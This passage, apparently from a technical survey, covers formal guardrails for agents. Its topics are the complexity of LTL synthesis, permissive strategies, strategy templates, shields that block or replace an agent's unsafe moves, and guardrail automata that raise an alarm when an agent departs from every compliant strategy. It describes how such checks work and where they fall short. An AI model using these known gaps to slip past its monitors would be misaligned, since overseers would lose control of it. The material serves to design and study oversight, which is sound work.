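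A nondeterministic automaton can guess which message will be repeated and store only that one. There are 2ⁿ possible messages of n bits, which gives the first exponential. But an agent in a game cannot base its move on a guess about what the environment will do later. The game therefore needs a deterministic automaton, which has to store the set of messages that have arrived so far, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets. For 5-bit messages, there are 32 possible messages and about 4.3 billion sets.

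Aminof and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on reachability and safety, analyze the complexity of each step in the usual chain of translations. Translating an LTLf formula into an alternating automaton (a compact intermediate form) takes linear time. Converting that into a nondeterministic automaton adds one exponential, and making it deterministic adds a second. Solving the game takes time polynomial in the size of the deterministic automaton.

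This hardness result is proved unconditionally, whereas most in computer science rest on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP. Some specifications will defeat any tool, including one built on machine learning. But the result concerns the worst formula of each length, so it doesn't show how hard a particular rule is. The refund rule has five subformulas, so the general bound on its automaton is 2 to the power 2⁵, again about 4.3 billion states, but the automaton needs only two. Aminof and colleagues also cite experiments in which making the automaton deterministic, the source of the second exponential, often takes only polynomial time.

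The hard cases do occur in practice, though, and their specifications can look simple. A binary counter is easy to describe, but its automaton has to distinguish every value of the counter, so each extra bit doubles the work.

### Ways round the worst case

One response is to restrict the formulas. In 2006 Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar introduced a fragment of LTL called generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). A GR(1) specification has starting conditions, "always" rules that relate each round to the next, and a liveness part of the form

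(G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) → (G F g₁ ∧ … ∧ G F gₙ).

If every assumption aᵢ holds infinitely often, every guarantee gⱼ must too. For the crossing, G F ¬train → G F up would require the barrier to be up infinitely often if the track is clear infinitely often.

The game for such a specification can be built directly from the values of the atoms, without the slow translation. Three nested fixpoints then give the winning region. The outermost is a greatest fixpoint, because after meeting one guarantee the agent must be able to go on to the next, forever. Inside it, a least fixpoint makes the agent reach that next guarantee in finitely many rounds. The innermost, another greatest fixpoint, covers the only exception, in which the play stays forever where some assumption is false. Each loop can run at most N times, where N is the number of positions, so Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar gave a running time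 of order N³. N can be exponential in the number of atoms, but avoiding the translation still removes one exponential, and designers can express many other rules in the fragment by adding atoms that record past events.

Duret-Lutz and colleagues name GR(1) and LTLf as the two main success stories of reactive synthesis. LTLf synthesis still takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, but in practice it benefits from using ordinary finite automata, which can be reduced to a unique smallest version in polynomial time. Obligation properties, which are Boolean combinations of safety and reachability properties, lie between LTLf and full LTL. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026) presents translation and game-solving methods specific to these properties, which are now part of the widely used Spot library.

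Even a small automaton needs a large explicit transition table when there are many atoms. With 20 atoms, a round can take 2²⁰ forms, just over a million, and the table needs an entry for each of them at every state. Duret-Lutz and colleagues call this alphabet explosion and observe that it always happens, unlike the doubly exponential growth of the automaton. They avoid the explicit table by using binary decision diagrams, which represent a function by testing one atom at a time and sharing identical parts. If only three atoms matter at some state, the diagram tests only those three. Duret-Lutz and colleagues then use the diagrams directly as the game board, where each node is a position at which one player sets one atom.

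Compositional methods break the formula into parts, build a small automaton for each, and shrink these automata before combining them. The tool Lisa splits a formula at its outermost "and", which suits a rule book made of many separate rules, while Lydia splits it at every operator. Both tools must finish the full automaton before solving the game. On-the-fly methods build the automaton while they solve the game, and stop once they determine whether the starting position is winning or losing. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) combines the two approaches, and *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) extends on-the-fly solving to agents that see only part of what happens. Each position in that game is a belief state, the set of situations that fit what the agent has observed.

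### What current tools can solve

The reactive synthesis competition, SYNTCOMP, provides the standard benchmarks for LTL. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) reports that in the 2025 synthesis track, ltlsynt, part of Spot, solved 1,297 of 1,586 specifications and SemML solved 1,295. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) later compared an improved SemML with competing tools on 1,585 of the competition's benchmarks, with a 30-minute limit per benchmark. The table shows how many each tool solved.

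| Tool | Realizability only | Strategy as a state machine | Strategy as a circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | not supported | 1,273 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 |

SemML follows the four steps above, using a parity game, but it builds only part of the automaton. A machine-learning model estimates which moves are likely to win, and the tool explores those first. A poor estimate slows the search but doesn't make the answer wrong, because an ordinary game solver still determines who wins.

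The benchmarks varied widely in difficulty, and that variation is more informative than the ranking of the tools. Every tool solved 924 of the benchmarks in under 10 seconds, but there were 128 that no tool solved in 30 minutes. The competition's organizers did not choose the benchmarks at random, so these proportions may not hold for the rules in a company's handbook. They do fit the theory, which says that most formulas are far from the worst case and a few are close to it.

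*Natural Synthesis* uses a large reasoning model instead of constructing an automaton and solving a game. The model reads the specification and writes a circuit in Verilog, a hardware description language. A model checker then either proves the circuit correct or returns a counterexample, which the reasoning model uses to repair the circuit. If the specification is unrealizable, the reasoning model must instead write a strategy for the environment. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of the 1,586 specifications at the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of repair. With reasoning switched off, it solved 123 at the first attempt.

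That is the highest count so far, but the comparison with SemML 2.0 is loose. The only dedicated synthesis tools in *Natural Synthesis*'s comparison are the 2025 competition versions of ltlsynt and SemML, and the two papers report different time limits for that competition (60 minutes in one and 30 in the other). The benchmarks are also public, so the model may have seen some of them in training, although the researchers removed names and comments. The individual results still hold because the model checker verifies each circuit. A more basic limitation for a guardrail is that the method produces one correct strategy and no winning region. If an agent proposes a move that differs from the one in that strategy, the circuit does not show whether the move is safe. The game solver in SemML, by contrast, can return several correct moves at a position.

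No single table compares all the recent LTLf tools. *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) found that its on-the-fly tool, Tople, generally beat tools that first build the whole automaton. A year later, *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* reported that its tool, Cosy, outperformed Tople and three others on 3,380 instances. Of these, 3,200 are random formulas and only 40 come from a set of specification patterns, so the result is weak evidence of how the tools perform on rules that people write. Duret-Lutz and colleagues report that their tool, ltlfsynt, compares favourably with existing ones on the competition's LTLf benchmarks.

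*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) deals with a harder task, finding a strategy that guarantees as much of an unrealizable conjunction as possible. All 1,145 of its benchmarks are such conjunctions. Four versions of the method solved between 1,005 and 1,060 of them within 300 seconds. In 30 cases, the tool ran out of time while still translating the individual formulas into automata.

### Adding a goal during a run

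All these tools require the complete specification before the agent starts. But a new instruction may arrive during the run, and the agent needs a strategy for both the old goal and the new one. Starting again with the conjunction of the two would be a mistake, because the old goal applies from the beginning of the run and the new one only from when it arrives. For example, an agent that has already collected an approval should not have to collect it again.

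*Incremental LTLf Synthesis* solves this by keeping the automaton for the old goal in memory and advancing it with each round. When a new goal arrives, the algorithm translates only that goal into an automaton, combines it with the old automaton in its current state, and solves the resulting game. If the starting position is winning, the agent switches to the new strategy. If it is losing, the goals conflict, and the agent finds this out before giving up its current strategy. An operator who lowered the tank's limit from 6 to 4 during a run would learn whether the goals conflict, whatever the level was at the time. The method does not determine which goal should take priority.

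Another approach is to progress the old formula through the history, add the new goal and translate the result into an automaton from scratch. Progression can make a formula exponentially longer, but De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the smallest automaton for the progressed formula is no larger than the one for the original, so the extra length only adds unnecessary work to the translation.

*Incremental LTLf Synthesis* compared the two approaches on four families of problems, with a limit of one hour per instance on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The version that stores automata added 892 of 1,230 goals, and the version that translates progressed formulas added 692. In the simplest plant-watering problem, adding a goal took an average of 9 seconds with stored automata and 155 seconds with progressed formulas. Neither version added any goals for binary counters of 9 or 10 bits, because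 both ran out of time while building the automaton for the counter itself.

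## From one strategy to all compliant strategies: permissive strategies, templates and shields

A synthesis tool returns one strategy, but a guardrail that held an agent to that strategy would in effect replace the agent. The strategy found for the water tank opens a free valve only at level 1. A guardrail built from this strategy would block an agent that also opens the valve at level 2, perhaps because pumping is cheap at that hour, even though that agent can also keep the level between 1 and 6 forever.

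If the guardrail has the full set of moves that a compliant strategy could make next, the agent can keep its own way of deciding. The guardrail then has to intervene only when the agent proposes a move outside that set.

### Allowing every safe move

An ordinary strategy gives a single move at each history, while a permissive strategy gives a set of allowed moves. A permissive strategy enforces a property if every trace has the property whichever allowed moves the agent picks. It is maximally permissive if it also allows every trace that any enforcing strategy can produce. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, point out that a game can have at most one maximally permissive strategy, apart from differences in notation, because any two would have to allow the same traces.

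Every safety game that the agent can win has one. With W as the winning region and δ as the transition function, the rule is to allow a move exactly when it keeps the play in W whatever the environment does:

Allowed(q) = { Y : δ(q, Y ∪ X) ∈ W for every environment move X }.

An agent that starts in W always has an allowed move, and if it makes only allowed moves, it never breaks the rule. Conversely, every enforcing strategy uses only allowed moves, because after any other move the environment could take the play out of W and force a violation from there.

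For the tank, this gives the following table for a free valve. (A committed valve has to stay open, so the agent has nothing to choose.)

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | allowed | allowed | blocked | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Close | blocked | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

At level 2, both moves are safe. At level 3, opening the valve may raise the level to 5, and the valve then stays open for another round, which may raise it to 7. A guardrail therefore has to act when the agent proposes to open the valve at level 3, even though that level is harmless and any overflow is two rounds away.

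The table gives the agent a choice only at level 2, but the agent can choose differently each time the tank returns to that level, and for any reason, so the seven allowed moves describe infinitely many strategies.

Control engineers arrived at the same construction in the 1980s. In the supervisory control theory of Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham, a supervisor can disable some of a machine's events, such as the opening of a valve, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a rise in the water level. A set of histories is controllable if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it. The union of two controllable sets is controllable, because an event that led out of the union would also lead out of one of the two sets. The specification therefore contains a largest controllable set. A supervisor that enforces this set disables as little as possible and lets the machine generate any of the remaining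 events.

### Why "eventually" has no maximal strategy

Combining strategies in this way fails for liveness. Suppose agent 1 at the level crossing has to satisfy F up. Any strategy that raises the barrier in some fixed round enforces the formula. A permissive strategy that includes all of these must let the agent keep the barrier down in every round, because for each round some of them raise it only later. An agent that always uses this permission never raises the barrier and so violates F up.

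A permissive strategy allows or forbids moves one at a time, so if it allows every finite prefix of an infinite trace, it allows the whole trace. This is harmless for safety properties, because any violation shows up in some finite prefix, but it is a problem for F up.

A formula can look like a liveness property and still have a maximally permissive strategy. One example is the rule G (refund → F confirmation) on infinite traces, when the confirmation has to come from a bank after the refund. The bank might never send it, so the agent can enforce the rule only by never making a refund, and "never refund" is a safety property. Rüdiger Ehlers and Bernd Finkbeiner named such properties "reactive safety" in 2011. Wen and colleagues report that these are exactly the properties for which maximally permissive strategies exist.

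### Settling for part of the set

For other properties, a designer can aim for a large set of strategies that is still safe to give the agent. In 2002, Julien Bernet, David Janin and Igor Walukiewicz proposed one such set, called a permissive strategy, which must include every memoryless strategy that enforces the property. A strategy is memoryless if its moves depend only on the current position in the game.

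The idea works because a memoryless strategy always makes the same move from the same position. Suppose a play in a parity game follows such a strategy and visits the same odd-numbered position twice with no higher number in between. The environment can then repeat the loop forever, and the agent loses because the largest recurring number is odd. A winning memoryless strategy can therefore visit each odd-numbered position at most once before a higher number appears. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz turned this limit into a safety rule by adding counters to the game, and the resulting safety game has a maximally permissive strategy.

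This target can be modest. In the game for F up, the formula is not yet satisfied in only one position, so the only memoryless strategy that enforces it raises the barrier at once. A rule that allows no delay would therefore count as permissive in this sense, as would one that allows a delay of five rounds.

A designer can also set the deadline directly. Wen and colleagues did this for a robot that had to keep returning to one of two corners of a grid. They added a counter of moves since the last visit and capped it. Each cap turns the task into a safety game. A higher cap allows more strategies, but no finite cap allows all the compliant ones.

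For LTLf tasks, where the agent decides when to stop, Shufang Zhu and Giuseppe De Giacomo showed in 2022 how to describe the complete set of compliant strategies with two permissive rules. The first lets the agent put off the goal as long as it stays in the winning region, and the second makes it move closer to the goal with each step. The agent may follow the first rule for any number of steps but must eventually switch to the second. The argument about F up still holds, because no set of allowed moves can express this requirement to switch. A guardrail that checks moves one at a time therefore still needs a way to decide when the agent has waited long enough.

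Even the complete set of compliant strategies does not protect options that the agent may want later. A cleaning robot might drive to a distant room with enough charge to finish its work there but too little to reach the charger. Zhu and De Giacomo (2022), in *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights*, call the cleaning a duty, which the robot must fulfil, and the recharging a right, which it may use or not. Their algorithm takes both as LTLf formulas, finds the positions from which the robot can still guarantee both, and constructs a strategy for the duty that stays within those positions. If the robot decides to recharge, it can switch to a strategy, derived from the same stored positions, that achieves both from that point on. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary LTLf synthesis. A guardrail based on this method would block some moves that the duty alone allows, to keep the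 right available.

### Strategy templates

Counters and deadlines enlarge the game and fix a limit in advance. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) instead keeps the original game and marks its moves. These marks form a strategy template, which describes infinitely many winning strategies.

Suppose that the train moves first at the crossing, so agent 1 can see whether the track is clear. It can raise the barrier with a motor or a hand crank. Three rules apply:

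- The barrier must never be up while the train is on the crossing.
- If the track is clear infinitely often, the barrier must be up infinitely often.
- The agent must eventually stop using the crank.

The table shows a template for these rules, with e standing for a marked move.

| Mark | Meaning | Marked moves at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Never take the move: G ¬e. | Raise the barrier, by either method, while the train is on the crossing. |
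| Co-live | Take the move only finitely often: F G ¬e. | Raise the barrier with the crank. |
| Live group | If the play is infinitely often at a position where one of the group's moves starts, take some move from the group infinitely often. | Raise the barrier, by either method, while the track is clear. |

Any strategy that obeys all the marks is compliant. The agent can raise the barrier in every clear round, in every tenth one, or after longer and longer pauses. The template sets no deadline, so it allows strategies that every fixed cap would exclude. An algorithm can extract a single strategy by deleting the unsafe and co-live moves and alternating among the rest at each position. This takes time linear in the number of moves. Computing the template has the same worst-case running time as the standard algorithm for solving the game.

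For safety games, the template is maximally permissive, but live groups can exclude winning strategies, as Anand and colleagues show with a small game. The agent starts at a and has to visit d infinitely often, returning to a after each visit. It can go straight from a to d, or to b, where the environment sends it either on to d or back to a. One winning strategy tries b first and goes straight to d only after being sent back. But the template requires the agent to use the direct move infinitely often, and this strategy never uses it if the environment always sends the agent on to d.

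In return, templates are easy to change during a run. If the crank at the crossing breaks, the agent can mark every move that uses it as unsafe and carry on with the motor. If the motor breaks for good, the only moves left in the live group use the crank, which the agent has to stop using at some point. The 2023 paper calls this a conflict. The algorithm must then solve the game again, and here it would find that no strategy satisfies all three rules. To add a new objective, the algorithm computes a template for that objective alone, combines it with the existing marks and starts again only if they conflict.

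Because live groups leave out some strategies, this procedure can report that an enforceable set of objectives is unenforceable. Anand and colleagues tested how much this matters by running their tool, PeSTel, on more than 1,400 games from the SYNTCOMP benchmarks with random objectives added. PeSTel never returned too small a winning region, although it ran out of time on one or two games. When all objectives were present at the start, it took 60 milliseconds on average, against 47 for GenZiel, a solver that always finds the full winning region. When the objectives arrived one at a time, PeSTel took 91 milliseconds and GenZiel, which had to start again each time, took 208. In a separate test on over 200 games, most still had no conflict after 30% of the moves had randomly become unavailable. Random objectives and faults may be easier to handle than real ones, which tend to affect related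 moves together.

### Shields

A shield is a synthesized component that restricts an agent to a set of allowed moves while the agent runs. Roderick Bloem, Bettina Könighofer and colleagues introduced the idea in 2015 for hardware and other reactive systems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The paper's shield can sit at either of two points in the loop between agent and environment.

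A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed moves before it acts. With the tank at level 3, the list would contain only "close". A post-posed shield acts after the agent has proposed a move, passing the move on if it is allowed and otherwise substituting one that is. At level 3, it would replace "open" with "close". The agent doesn't need to know that a post-posed shield exists, so an engineer can add one to a finished system. The agent can also rank several moves, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one.

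Alshiekh and colleagues require a shield to be correct and to interfere as little as possible. To prove minimal interference, they construct, for any move the shield blocks, an environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, but in which the move would lead to a violation with nonzero probability, whatever the agent did afterwards. A shield that allowed the move therefore could not guarantee the rule.

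The model used to compute the shield can be much simpler than the agent's environment. The tank used here is a reduced version of one by Alshiekh and colleagues, which holds 100 litres and has a valve that must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The agent must learn to save energy without being told how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, but the shield needs only the limits on inflow and outflow. The resulting game has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve when the water is above level 93.

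The original work on shields also covered how quickly a shield returns control to the agent after a correction. If the agent proposes to close the valve of the small tank at level 1, the shield has to open it and keep it open for a second round. A k-stabilizing shield is guaranteed to return control within k rounds, as long as the agent makes no further mistake during them. For some specifications no such k exists, because an uncooperative agent could keep the shield in charge indefinitely. Könighofer and colleagues therefore described admissible shields in 2017, which return control as soon as possible if the agent cooperates, but with no fixed limit on the number of rounds.

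### The first experiments with learning agents

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated settings. Two were grid worlds in which a robot had to visit coloured regions in a given order without hitting a wall or, in the larger grid, another moving agent. In the smaller grid, it also had to avoid standing on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds to synthesize. Only the unshielded robots received penalties for breaking the rules.

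In the second setting, a car learned to drive clockwise around a block. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation. The third was *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. The shield forced the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without divers. The agent scored about the same with and without the shield. In the water tank, shielded and unshielded agents both found the best policy (reinforcement learning's term for a strategy), but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

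A plausible reason for the faster learning is that when a post-posed shield replaces a move, the agent can learn from a single step about both the move it proposed and the one the shield executed. The designer has to decide what reward to give the proposed move. If the designer penalizes the move, the agent learns to avoid it but may still propose it. If the move instead gets the substitute's reward, the agent has no reason to avoid unsafe moves, and they may become part of its final policy. In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training.

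These problems were small. The rules were all safety properties, so a shield of this type could keep the submarine from running out of air but could not make it rescue anyone.

### Shielding for liveness

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, use strategy templates to extend shields to liveness. The name stands for Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields. A STARs shield works on policies that assign a probability to each move, and it adjusts these probabilities according to the marks:

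- An unsafe move gets probability 0.
- A co-live move loses γ for each time the agent has already taken it.
- A move in a live group gains γ for each time the play has been at one of the group's starting positions since the agent last took a move from the group.

The number γ is the enforcement parameter, which an operator can change during a run. The shield then rescales the values to add up to 1, replaces any value at or below a small threshold θ with 0, and rescales again.

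At the crossing, suppose the motor is the only way to raise the barrier and the policy uses it with probability 0.2 when the track is clear. Let γ and θ both be 0.1. After ten clear rounds with the barrier down, the value for "raise" is 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.2, and the value for "keep down" is still 0.8. Rescaling gives a 60% chance of raising the barrier. After 70 such rounds, the values are 7.2 and 0.8, so "keep down" has a probability of exactly 0.1. Because this does not exceed the threshold, the shield sets it to 0, and the barrier is certain to go up. The count then returns to zero.

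The shield thus turns "infinitely often" into a deadline that depends on the policy and that the operator can change. Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy always follows the template and therefore satisfies the specification from any position in the winning region. Their proof requires the policy to give every available move a positive probability, which a small adjustment can ensure.

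They tested STARs on three benchmarks. The first was a set of 383 random grid worlds in which a robot had learned to collect reward in one region and the shield made it keep returning to another. Over runs of 100,000 steps, a higher γ led to more visits to the second region and less reward, and the trade-off was steeper when the two regions were far apart. A simpler method, which only made the policy more random, led to far fewer visits for a similar reward.

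The second benchmark tested scale using Overcooked-AI, a cooking game for cooperating agents. The shield had to make the agents keep producing soups that met extra recipe requirements. The game graphs had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states. Each shield was computed once, before the agents started, which took up to about an hour.

The third was a simulated lunar lander whose policy had learned to land safely but not to aim for the landing pad. Anand and colleagues ran the simulation from 200 random starting conditions.

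| Policy | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land there |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety shield | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield was meant to stop the lander from leaving the area or landing off the pad, but it did not make the lander move towards the pad. Adding the liveness marks raised the share of runs that landed on the pad from 31% to 87%. This result has no formal guarantee, because the lander's physics has eight continuous dimensions and the shield used a 60 × 60 grid of positions in which each action moves the lander by one cell. The template was correct for the grid, but the 13% of runs that missed the pad show that the grid was not an accurate model of the lander.

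### What a shield costs

When a safety rule is enforced with an accurate model, a maximally permissive shield lowers an agent's performance only as much as the rule itself does. The shield takes away moves the agent may have learned to use well, but it leaves every compliant strategy available, including the one with the highest reward. Wen and colleagues confirmed this for a robot on a 4 × 4 grid that had to avoid another robot and earned reward when the two stood diagonally to each other. The robot learned to earn the theoretical maximum, which was between 7.29 and 10 depending on its starting position.

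With liveness requirements, a permissive strategy can exclude some compliant behavior, so the shield itself can cause some of the lost reward. Wen and colleagues measured this loss on a 3 × 3 grid where the agent also had to keep returning to one of two corners. The maximum possible reward was again 10, but a memoryless permissive strategy reached only 5.74. With a cap of 4 moves between visits, the reward rose to 8.09. With a cap of 20 it rose to 9.86, but learning took 276 seconds instead of about 10. Raising the cap can shrink the remaining gap without ever closing it. For example, if an agent earns reward for each round in which it postpones a required action, delaying one more round always earns more, so no compliant strategy is the best.

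STARs has a similar guarantee. For discounted reward, a small enough γ and θ keep the loss of reward below any chosen amount if the agent can satisfy the specification from every position. For long-run average reward, the agent must also be able to travel back and forth between the goal and the places where it earns its reward. A small γ also makes the agent reach the goal less often, so an operator who needs frequent visits has to accept the loss of reward measured in the grid-world experiments.

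How a shield corrects moves can also affect what a robot learns. In the larger grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues, the only shielded robot to find the best path submitted a ranking of three moves and received no penalty for corrections. Shielded robots that proposed a single move or were penalized for corrections settled on a worse path. The shields enforced the same rule, so the difference came from how the shield and the learning algorithm interacted.

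A cautious model can also make a shield block safe actions. The tank's shield blocks opening the valve at levels 3 and 4 because an open valve might let in two units per round. If the operators can establish that the inflow never exceeds one unit, opening is safe up to level 4, and a new shield would allow it. If they are wrong, that shield can let the tank overflow.

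## The guardrail automaton: detecting a move no compliant strategy would make

A shield restricts an agent by computing its allowed moves in advance. An observer who has only a record of the run must instead decide whether any compliant strategy could have produced that record. Aminof and colleagues call this the guardrail problem in their work on strategy spaces. Given an agent's specification, the task is to build a deterministic automaton that accepts exactly the histories consistent with no compliant strategy. The automaton reads completed rounds and raises an alarm when it accepts a history.

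For a plain rule φ, the set S of compliant strategies is Enf(φ). The examples below all use plain rules. If a specification also contains assumptions about the other agents, S is a different set, but the definition of the guardrail automaton stays the same.

### Building the automaton

The construction has three steps:

1. Build a deterministic automaton on infinite traces that accepts exactly Cns(S), the traces that some compliant strategy can produce.
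2. For each state, check whether the automaton would accept any trace at all if it started there. A state from which it accepts nothing is called empty.
3. Keep the states and transitions, drop the old acceptance condition, and make the empty states the alarm states.

Suppose a history h is consistent with a compliant strategy σ. If the agent keeps following σ, the result is an infinite trace in Cns(S) that begins with h, whatever the others do. The state after h is therefore not empty, and the automaton raises no alarm. Conversely, if the state after h is not empty, some trace in Cns(S) begins with h. Some compliant strategy can produce that trace, so h is consistent with that strategy.

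The first step is possible because a finite automaton can recognize Cns(S) whenever S comes from LTL specifications, as Aminof and colleagues showed in 2025. For a plain rule φ, the construction can follow the description of the core. It takes the automaton for φ and solves the game on it. If the agent can no longer enforce φ after a move, the construction redirects the transitions for that move to a rejecting dead end. The new automaton is at most linearly larger than the old one.

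### One-time cost and cost per round

Building a guardrail automaton takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, and the automaton can have doubly exponentially many states. No method can avoid doubly exponential time for every specification, because deciding whether a single history should trigger an alarm is already 2EXPTIME-complete. Even checking the empty history requires solving the realizability problem, since the empty history is consistent with a compliant strategy exactly when such a strategy exists. Checking a log of three rounds may therefore take as much work as synthesizing a controller.

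All this work comes before the run. While the agent acts, the program only stores the current state and follows one transition per round, however long the history has become. (A doubly exponential number of states would still need exponentially many bits to number them, so memory could become a problem for the worst formulas.)

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, draw the same distinction for ordinary monitors. Generating a monitor often adds negligible overhead because it happens only once, whereas running it slows down the system under observation. They also generated monitors for a well-known collection of real specifications, almost all of which had fewer than 100 states and transitions. Building a guardrail automaton also requires solving a game, so these sizes are only a rough guide.

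### The automaton for the crossing

Suppose agent 1 sets the barrier in each round before agent 2 decides whether the train enters, and the rule is G ¬(up ∧ train). The automaton for the rule has one state for "not broken so far" and another for "broken". If agent 1 raises the barrier, it can no longer guarantee compliance, so the construction redirects every round with "up" to the dead end, whether or not a train comes. The automaton accepts no continuation from the dead end, which therefore becomes the alarm state.

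```
 guardrail automaton:   start → quiet ───── up ──────→ alarm

 ordinary monitor:      start → quiet ── up ∧ train ─→ alarm
```

Both automata stay in "quiet" in all other rounds, and neither ever leaves "alarm". The table runs them side by side.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | no | yes | no | yes |
| train | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Ordinary monitor | quiet | quiet | quiet | alarm |
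| Guardrail automaton | quiet | alarm | alarm | alarm |

In round 1, agent 1 raises the barrier, and no train happens to come. The guardrail automaton raises its alarm in that round, two rounds before a train comes while the barrier is up.

The timing of the alarm also shows which move caused it. Aminof and colleagues point out that the history through the previous round was still consistent with some compliant strategy. If the agent had followed that strategy for one more round, there would have been no alarm, whatever the others did. The alarm is permanent because later rounds cannot undo an earlier move.

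If the train moves first, the two automata are identical, because compliant strategies can then produce every trace that satisfies the rule.

### How an alarm can come before the earliest possible one

In the standard theory of monitoring, a bad prefix of a formula is a history that permanently violates it, and a good prefix is one that permanently satisfies it. The monitors of Bauer and colleagues return "false" on a bad prefix, "true" on a good prefix and "inconclusive" otherwise. They report a violation as early as possible, at the shortest bad prefix.

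A guardrail automaton can still raise an alarm earlier than an ordinary monitor because it detects the bad prefixes of Cns(S) instead of those of φ. The ordinary monitor raises no alarm as long as some continuation satisfies φ, even one in which the train stays away by luck. Since Cns(Enf(φ)) is a subset of φ, every bad prefix of φ is also a bad prefix of Cns(Enf(φ)), so for plain rules the guardrail alarm never comes later than the monitor's.

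Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) argue in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* that "inconclusive" is best understood as the absence of a truth value. They use the formula F a ∨ F ¬a to show that the verdict on a formula cannot always be computed from the verdicts on its parts. Before the first round, this formula is already certain to be true because a will be either true or false, but neither F a nor F ¬a is settled.

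Guardrail automata built separately for each rule can miss conflicts between rules. Suppose an agent makes one tool call per round, and one rule requires a confirmation right after each refund while another requires a log entry right after each refund. An automaton built for either rule alone does not flag a refund. Under both rules, any refund makes a violation unavoidable because the agent cannot make both calls in the next round. To catch this at the refund, the designer has to build the automaton for the conjunction of the rules.

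### Monitoring realizability

*Monitoring Realizability* (Ehlers and Finkbeiner, 2011) had already used games in monitoring. Its monitor reports "violation" on a bad prefix and "fulfilled" on a good one. On any other history, it reports "realizable" if the system can still enforce the specification and "unrealizable" if the environment can force a violation.

One example is a car's ignition controller. It must charge a coil before each spark, may start charging only when an ignition request comes in, and must eventually answer each request with a spark. Suppose a request arrives and the controller fails to charge the coil in the next step. If no further request comes, the controller can never charge the coil and so cannot produce the required spark. The monitor reports "unrealizable", and the engineer knows the controller has a bug. An ordinary monitor reports nothing, because another request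 may still come. If another request does arrive and the controller charges the coil this time, the status returns to "realizable".

This monitor checks the situation after each complete round, while a guardrail automaton checks the moves that led to it. In the water tank example, the level must stay between 1 and 6. At level 3, the agent opens the valve, which then has to stay open for a second round. The table compares the monitor's and the automaton's verdicts for three inflows.

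| Water added in the two rounds | Level afterwards | Ordinary monitor | Realizability monitor | Guardrail automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 3 | no alarm | realizable throughout | alarm in the first round |
| 2, then 1 | 6 | no alarm | unrealizable, then realizable | alarm in the first round |
| 2, then 2 | 7 | alarm in the second round | unrealizable, then violation | alarm in the first round |

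The agent made the same decision in all three runs, but only the guardrail automaton gives the same verdict each time. For plain rules, a realizability monitor would give the same verdicts as the automaton if the monitor also checked the game between the agent's move and the environment's response, and never cleared its alarm.

A guardrail alarm does not show whether the system is in danger now, so an operator deciding what to do next may still need the realizability monitor. Ehlers and Finkbeiner refine the "unrealizable" verdict by checking whether the environment can force a violation within finitely many rounds. The tank's environment can, but the ignition controller's can only withhold requests forever, so the violation never becomes final at any particular moment. They suggest that an aircraft pilot might make an emergency landing in a case like the tank's, but fly on and report the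 fault after landing in a case like the ignition controller's.

### From detection to prevention

A guardrail automaton reads complete rounds, so at the crossing it raises the alarm only when the barrier is already up. Aminof and colleagues present it only as a detector, but their definition of consistency also lets a program test a move before the agent makes it.

What a strategy prescribes depends only on what the agent has seen. In the current round, that includes the moves of those who go before it, but not the moves of those who go at the same time or later. The unseen moves therefore cannot change the verdict on the agent's move, and a filter can fill them in arbitrarily. In each round, it does the following:

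1. It records the moves that the agent has seen and takes the agent's proposed move.
2. It sets all the remaining atoms to false, or to any other values, and looks up the automaton's next state.
3. If that is an alarm state, it blocks the move and tests another. Otherwise it lets the agent make the move.
4. When the round is over, it returns to the state from before the test and advances the automaton with the moves that everyone actually made.

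If agent 1 proposes to raise the barrier, the automaton moves to "alarm" whether the filter fills in a train or no train, so the filter blocks the move. An ordinary monitor's output would differ between the two cases. A cautious designer could block any move that might trigger the monitor by the end of the round. This would work at the crossing but not at the tank, where looking one round ahead is not enough.

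If the specification is realizable, the filter always leaves the agent at least one move. As long as there has been no alarm, the history is consistent with some compliant strategy σ. Whatever the earlier movers do in this round, σ prescribes a response that passes the test. The filter never blocks an agent that follows a compliant strategy, because none of that agent's histories raises an alarm.

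### Why filtering secures safety rules

If at least one strategy enforces a safety property P, and the filter tests every move the agent proposes, then every resulting trace satisfies P, whatever the other agents do and however the agent chooses its proposals.

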